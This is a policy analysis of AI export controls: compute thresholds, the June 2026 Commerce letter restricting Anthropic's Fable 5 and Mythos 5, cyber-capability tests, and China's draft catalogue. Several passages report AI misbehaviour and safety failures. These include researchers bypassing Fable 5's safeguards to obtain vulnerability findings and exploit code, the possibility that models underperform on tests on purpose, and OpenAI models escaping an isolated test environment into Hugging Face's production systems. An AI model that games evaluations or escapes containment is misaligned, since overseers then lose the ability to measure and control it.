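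The threshold would have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably GPT-5, both capable models. Anyone could then have received their weights without a license under 4E091. Missing capable models is the more serious way for this control to fail, because it was meant to prevent irreversible leaks.

The threshold would also have failed in a different way, by covering weaker models. DeepSeek published R1 a month before GPT-4.5 appeared, and R1 scores about 2 points higher than GPT-4.5 and slightly higher than Grok 3. These differences are too small to prove that R1 is better, but a foreign company that could download R1 for free had little reason to steal either closed model. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 would still have been controlled, because BIS had defined its exemption for weaker models by the number of operations used in training.

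The ECI measures general ability, but BIS was concerned with cyberattacks and weapons. GPT-4.5 might answer questions about viruses better than its score suggests. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the threshold sorted models poorly by general ability, but weaker evidence that it did so by danger.

BIS had deliberately left out open models, so they did not expose an error in the same sense. But they show how quickly the compute needed for a given score was falling. Kimi K2.5 has about the same ECI as Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier, and took roughly 1 percent as much training compute.

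### How many models have crossed

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted two public models above the threshold in April 2025. It forecast a median of 7 by the end of that year (90 percent range 3 to 11) and 24 by the end of 2026 (12 to 38). A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 in a conservative scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one.

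The threshold would have covered at least three known models. Three is the low end of the first forecast's range for the end of 2025, and none of the three models is from 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Part of the shortfall is real, because developers were making progress without crossing the threshold. Epoch noted in September 2025 that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute (about 6 × 10^25 operations). The forecasts had extrapolated from years in which progress came mainly from larger training runs.

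The rest is probably secrecy. Epoch estimates that one of the largest AI data centers, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, the whole site needs

10^26 ÷ (7 × 10^5 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 × 10^5 seconds,

or about four days. Companies do not have to use their chips this way, as GPT-5 showed. But Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, which would put it well above the threshold. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led its capability index. It would be surprising if both were under 10^26.

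BIS would also have counted differently from Epoch, which treats a base model and all versions post-trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. 4E091 controlled the weights of each closed version above the threshold separately, including versions that customers had fine-tuned. A company with one very large base model could therefore have had dozens of sets of weights to license.

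### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers a threshold tied to the largest training run so far, such as one-tenth of it. It forecasts that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 (with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35), which would keep regulators' workload roughly constant.

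If officials had reset the threshold every three months, it would have started 2025 at 5 × 10^24 operations, because the largest run on record was then Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 would all have exceeded it. By July, GPT-4.5 would have raised the threshold to 3.8 × 10^25, which Grok 4 and GPT-5 both exceed. The moving threshold would have covered all five closed models for which the table gives an estimate.

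It would also have covered many lesser models, and it would not have corrected the ranking, since GPT-4.5 would still have counted as using almost six times as much training compute as GPT-5. If officials had updated the threshold immediately after each release, Grok 3 would have raised it to 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week later with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25, would then have fallen below it.

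Calculating the threshold would also have required knowing the size of the largest training run. OpenAI could not have calculated it for GPT-5 without figures from xAI. The government could have set the threshold from confidential reports, but President Trump had rescinded the order that required those reports.

A moving threshold would also remove older models from control. After a run of 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and Grok 4 would no longer need a license. This fits BIS's argument that it is pointless to control what others already have. It is harder to justify if the concern is misuse, because a model does not become safer when another company trains a bigger one. Kumar and Manning point out in their forecast that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative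 to the frontier.

### How far open models are behind

A license requirement can keep a capability from a foreign buyer only until someone publishes an open model that has it. A foreign bank that cannot get a closed model's weights in January may be able to download a comparable open model by summer.

To measure this delay, Epoch took the best open model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 and looked for the last date on which it would have been statistically level with the best model in the world. The average gap was four months. If the open model had to outscore the earlier leader, the gap was six months. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

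The evidence suggests a somewhat longer delay for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test single skills and nearly seven on long attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index in October 2026. The two institutes used different tests, so Epoch's figure does not show that the gap had widened again.

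AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The rule would have let defenders abroad do this through an API. When models improve quickly, a half-year delay also matters after the open equivalent arrives, because a buyer who waited for it is still half a year behind.

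### Kimi K3 and the tests of July 2026

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places Kimi K3 very near the frontier on general benchmarks at its launch on July 16, 2026. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and came second to Claude Fable 5 on another.

A week later, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. BIS had given CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, part of the job of comparing closed models with open ones. The main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent and the leading American models averaged 76 percent.

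The difference was clearest at the highest level, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two most reliable closed models. The network had no active defenders, so real companies should be harder to attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that a handful of closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously attack weakly defended networks.

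They also point out that the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison doesn't reflect how customers normally use those models. It is the right comparison for an export control on weights, because someone who holds the weights can run them without the developer's monitoring and filters. A more serious limitation is that the institutes ran only a few tests and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

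In July 2026, the best closed models had a dangerous skill that no downloadable model had. BIS had designed control 4E091 for this situation. Whether it would have applied to those models depends on how many operations were used to train them, which their developers have not disclosed.

The advantage was also temporary. In October, Epoch gave Z.ai's newer open model, GLM-5.3, public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

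## Export controls on AI models after the rule: the June 2026 letters and China's draft thresholds

In June 2026 the Commerce Department enforced export controls on an AI model for the first time, through a letter to one company. It acted because of what the company's newest models could reportedly do in a cyberattack. It did not use ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights trained with 10^26 or more operations, although that entry was still in the regulations. In October, China proposed its own export restrictions, and one of its criteria was the old US threshold of 10^26 operations.

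### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. These included *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

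Three days later, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter* from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to impose a license requirement on a named company without issuing a general rule. Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export either model and faced criminal and civil penalties for exporting without one, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

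Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

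The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official saying something similar. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) responded that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

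Anthropic later reproduced the Amazon findings with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

These tests are good evidence that the Amazon report had not exposed any unusual ability, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. They are weaker evidence that the government had nothing to fear, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a more general way around those safeguards would have given the public the same abilities, though nobody had found one by the end of June.

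Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing models, was responsible for such assessments. None of these accounts mentions training compute.

### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including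 China and Russia.

Lutnick did not need 4E091 for either. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both treated the diffusion rule as already gone, but it stayed in the regulations until November. 4E091 would have been little use to him anyway, because BIS had left API access and the permanent employees of American companies out of its license requirement. A customer in Toronto could have kept using Fable 5 no matter how much compute Anthropic had used to train it.

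The authorities Lutnick did cite were an awkward fit for the order. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knew of no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on those grounds. BIS could have argued, as it had for chips, that a Chinese agency might get access through a company in a third country, but Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

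Treating the use of a model as an export was the greater legal departure. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Industry had relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website.

If a lawyer in Canada asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract, the model runs on a server and she receives only the summary, not the weights or the code. To call this an export of the model, Commerce has to show that Anthropic sent the model abroad or "released" it to her. Harvard Law Review argues that Anthropic did neither. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

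Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to laboriously reverse engineering source code from object code, and BIS leaves object code out of its deemed-export rule despite that possibility. The comparison understates how well distillation works, since DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to transfer much of R1's mathematical skill to other models. But that would justify limiting customers who collect answers on a large scale, which the lawyer in Canada does not do.

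Another theory treats the models' answers as the export. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack, in which case Anthropic would export technology each time it sent such an answer abroad. A contract summary would not qualify, so the theory supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. The theory also fits the letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to make.

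In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that used Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, before any court had settled the question, and doing so probably removed most of the reason for a court to rule. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

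### How the restrictions ended

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption covered organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the organizations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

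The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, while Fable 5 remained restricted. This makes sense if the risk depends on who uses a model as well as on what it can do. BIS applied the same logic in the diffusion rule, which let companies from partner countries receive weights without a license. A company could determine for itself whether it qualified for that exception, whereas in June it had to be on Lutnick's list.

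Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

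A better filter is a sensible fix for a problem with API access, because every request passes through the developer's servers. It would not help with exported weights, since whoever holds them can run the model without the filter.

The government also expected developers to approach it before their next releases. Under a June 2 executive order, they could voluntarily give it access to a model up to 30 days before release. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly completed the resulting framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary in name only.

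Kessler's testimony supports that description. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate, and Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order.

### China's draft catalogue

China had begun considering its own export limits by then. Its Ministry of Commerce had been holding private talks since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. Companies reportedly warned against tighter controls. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* noted that downloadable weights had helped Chinese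 models spread abroad.

On October 16 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export license. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which draws on the announcement and the ministry's explanation of it, counts 14 that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a license.

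The ministries define some of the AI entries by data or purpose. They would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, central government work or critical information infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities.

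The ministries proposed restricting the weights of a large model if it meets any one of several tests. The tests include 10^26 training operations and a size of 2 trillion weights.

The size test adds little for a model that uses all its weights for every token. With 2 trillion weights, such a model reaches 10^26 operations after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12 tokens,

or about 8 trillion, roughly half of what Moonshot used for the much smaller Kimi K2. Almost any serious training run would take it past both thresholds. But a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a twentieth of its weights for each token would need about 170 trillion tokens to cross the compute threshold. The size test therefore mainly brings in large mixture-of-experts models, which several Chinese developers build.

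Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights but probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the ministries count all of a model's weights and not just the active ones, a closed model of the same design would be restricted because of its size. 4E091 would probably not have restricted its export from the United States.

The ministries also distinguish between transferring a technology and providing access to it. They would leave some digital services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A Brazilian bank, for example, might be unable to get a copy of a Chinese model but still be able to pay for access to it. On this point China's draft is closer to the diffusion rule than to Lutnick's letter.

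Companies have had to register certain exports in advance since October 16, although the catalogue was only a draft, open for public comment until November 15. Registration lets officials see what companies plan to export before any new licensing requirement takes effect.

The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Token Runner interpreted the revision as China's response to American chip controls. Both explanations could be true, since China now has AI technology that it might want to keep and that foreigners want to buy.

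The draft's effect will depend largely on how officials treat open-weight releases. In the United States, posting weights on a public website took them outside the EAR. If China treated posting as an export, the government could stop companies from publishing their largest models. If it did not, the thresholds would matter much less, because China's leading developers publish most of their best models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within days of the announcement. The release is weak evidence about the final rules, because the catalogue was not yet in force and GLM-5.3 may not meet any of the tests.

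### Compute, named models and alternative tests

The two governments have now tried or proposed three ways of deciding which models to control:

| | Compute threshold (4E091) | Named models (June 2026 letter) | Alternative tests (China's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to exporters | Before training | None | Before training, for compute and size |
| Ease of checking | Needs the developer's records | No measurement needed | Size is visible in the weights; compute needs records |
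| Response to post-training | Counts the operations, whatever they achieve | Can respond to new test results | Same as 4E091 for compute; size usually stays the same |
| Reach over API use | None | All foreign users | Leaves out some services |
| Room for arbitrary decisions | Mostly in licensing | In choosing the model, the recipients and the end date | Mostly in licensing and in the entries defined by purpose |

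A published threshold lets a developer decide before training where to store the weights and which customers to promise a copy. Anthropic had spent weeks working with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards, but three days after launch it lost the right to serve foreign users.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what notice other developers would get (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated all models by one standard, and what criteria it would use to end the restriction. A company subject to 4E091 could have answered the equivalent questions by reading the regulation, despite its ambiguities.

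The lack of criteria made it hard to tell whether the government was treating Anthropic fairly. Anthropic's tests suggested that rival models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had stopped working with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating the export restrictions as proof that this decision had been right. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but published criteria would have let outsiders check whether he had.

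The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not require their formal approval and that this letter had not gone through interagency review.

A published threshold limits officials' discretion but does not remove it. Under 4E091, BIS officials would still have decided whether the Brazilian bank's security was good enough to overcome a presumption of denial. But they could not have controlled one company's closed model and exempted a rival's closed model trained with the same number of operations.

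The strongest argument for naming models is that it lets officials respond to what a model can do. Suppose the distilled 32-billion-weight student model from the earlier example were excellent at breaking into computer networks. It would fall far below both thresholds, at about 2 percent of the compute threshold and 1.6 percent of the Chinese size threshold, but BIS could name it in a letter as soon as testers discovered this ability. China might be able to control it under its entry for technology that finds vulnerabilities, which depends on a model's purpose and has no minimum size.

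A letter is also easy to withdraw. Commerce imposed and lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 within 18 days, while the unused control on weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months. But speed helps less for weights than for API access, which officials can stop after a release because the developer still controls the servers. If officials discover a danger after a foreign customer has received the weights, they can forbid further copies by letter but cannot retrieve the first one. A control that applies before export therefore has an advantage for weights, even if its test is crude.

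Requiring a license for any model that reaches at least one of several thresholds can miss fewer models than using a single threshold. If a developer cuts training compute by using many experts, for example, the model may still be large enough to need a license. But each added threshold also covers some harmless models. A translation model with 2.1 trillion weights would need a license however little information about weapons it contained, unless its developer removed some of the least-used experts to get below the size limit.

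Adding the size test also makes checking easier, because an official can measure a model's size from the file alone. With a named model, the difficulty is deciding when a modified version is still the same model. If Anthropic had fine-tuned Mythos 5 and renamed it, Lutnick might have had to send another letter to cover the new version.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS instead identify the technical characteristics that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular control list. This would keep some of the letter's flexibility, and all developers would know what puts a model under control. A control based on test results, such as whether a model can complete a simulated network attack, would account for post-training better than a count of operations does. But a developer can make its model do badly on purpose, a problem Heim and Koessler raised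 about capability tests in general, so the government would have to run the tests itself or supervise them closely.

### The dispute over open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can control them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the resulting risks, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

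The case for restricting publication rests on this loss of control. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its programming agent against about thirty organizations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group used a closed model, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse, but Anthropic could notice the misuse because the requests ran through its service. If the group had run downloaded weights on its own computers, no developer could have seen the requests. Developers also cannot rely on the safeguards they train into an open model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests of July 2026.

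Woodward and Rogoyski give reasons to keep open models available. Two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so most other countries cannot realistically build their own. The June shutdown showed that they can lose access to American models within hours. An open model they have already downloaded is insurance against that, even if it is less capable, and defenders as well as attackers can use it.

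China's draft makes this insurance less certain. A government can keep the weights it already has, but they will become outdated if China stops its companies from publishing new ones. Gradient Flow advised businesses that depend on Chinese open models to have a backup provider. Restricting open weights in the United States would increase dependence on Chinese developers, which many American officials want to reduce.

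Experts also disagree about how much a capable model helps an attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that by early 2026 the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 an attempt, but that their attacks were fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. Fixing these would help against every model, including those already online, but cheap automated attacks give organizations less time to do it.

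Khawam's points in the supply chain could include chips, which a government can withhold before a model is trained. BIS took this approach in November 2026, when it restricted remote access to chips and repealed the control on weights. Restricting chips limits how many advanced models embargoed countries can train, whether or not the developers publish them, but it doesn't affect models that already exist. A government could also test models before publication, which would work for American developers and for foreign developers that cooperate.

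Woodward and Rogoyski would pay more attention to how companies run their models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Export licenses and limits on publication would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers.

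An American law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, rules that forbid people to publish something until an official approves. In the closest precedent, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that an encryption program's source code was protected speech and that the export licensing rules for it were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, which left the question open.

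Weights are harder to classify than source code. A programmer can read source code and learn an idea from it, but nobody can read 500 billion numbers, which suggests that weights are more like a machine part than a text. But researchers do learn from weights by studying them with software, and developers publish them partly to share what they have found. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

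The Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship suggests what such protections might be. It required film licensing boards to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and it entitled distributors to a prompt court ruling. Applied to weights, these conditions would rule out an order like the June letter, which took effect at once, gave no reasons and set no deadline. A published threshold would do better because it limits what officials can decide. It would still need a fast review for developers whose models exceed the threshold but pose little danger, and BIS had set no deadline tied to court review for 4E091.

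The same protections would be hard to reconcile with national security reviews that rely on classified evidence, and they might give officials too little time to test a complicated model. Restricting only exports of closed weights would be easier for a government, because a developer that sends a secret file to one customer is not trying to communicate with the public.
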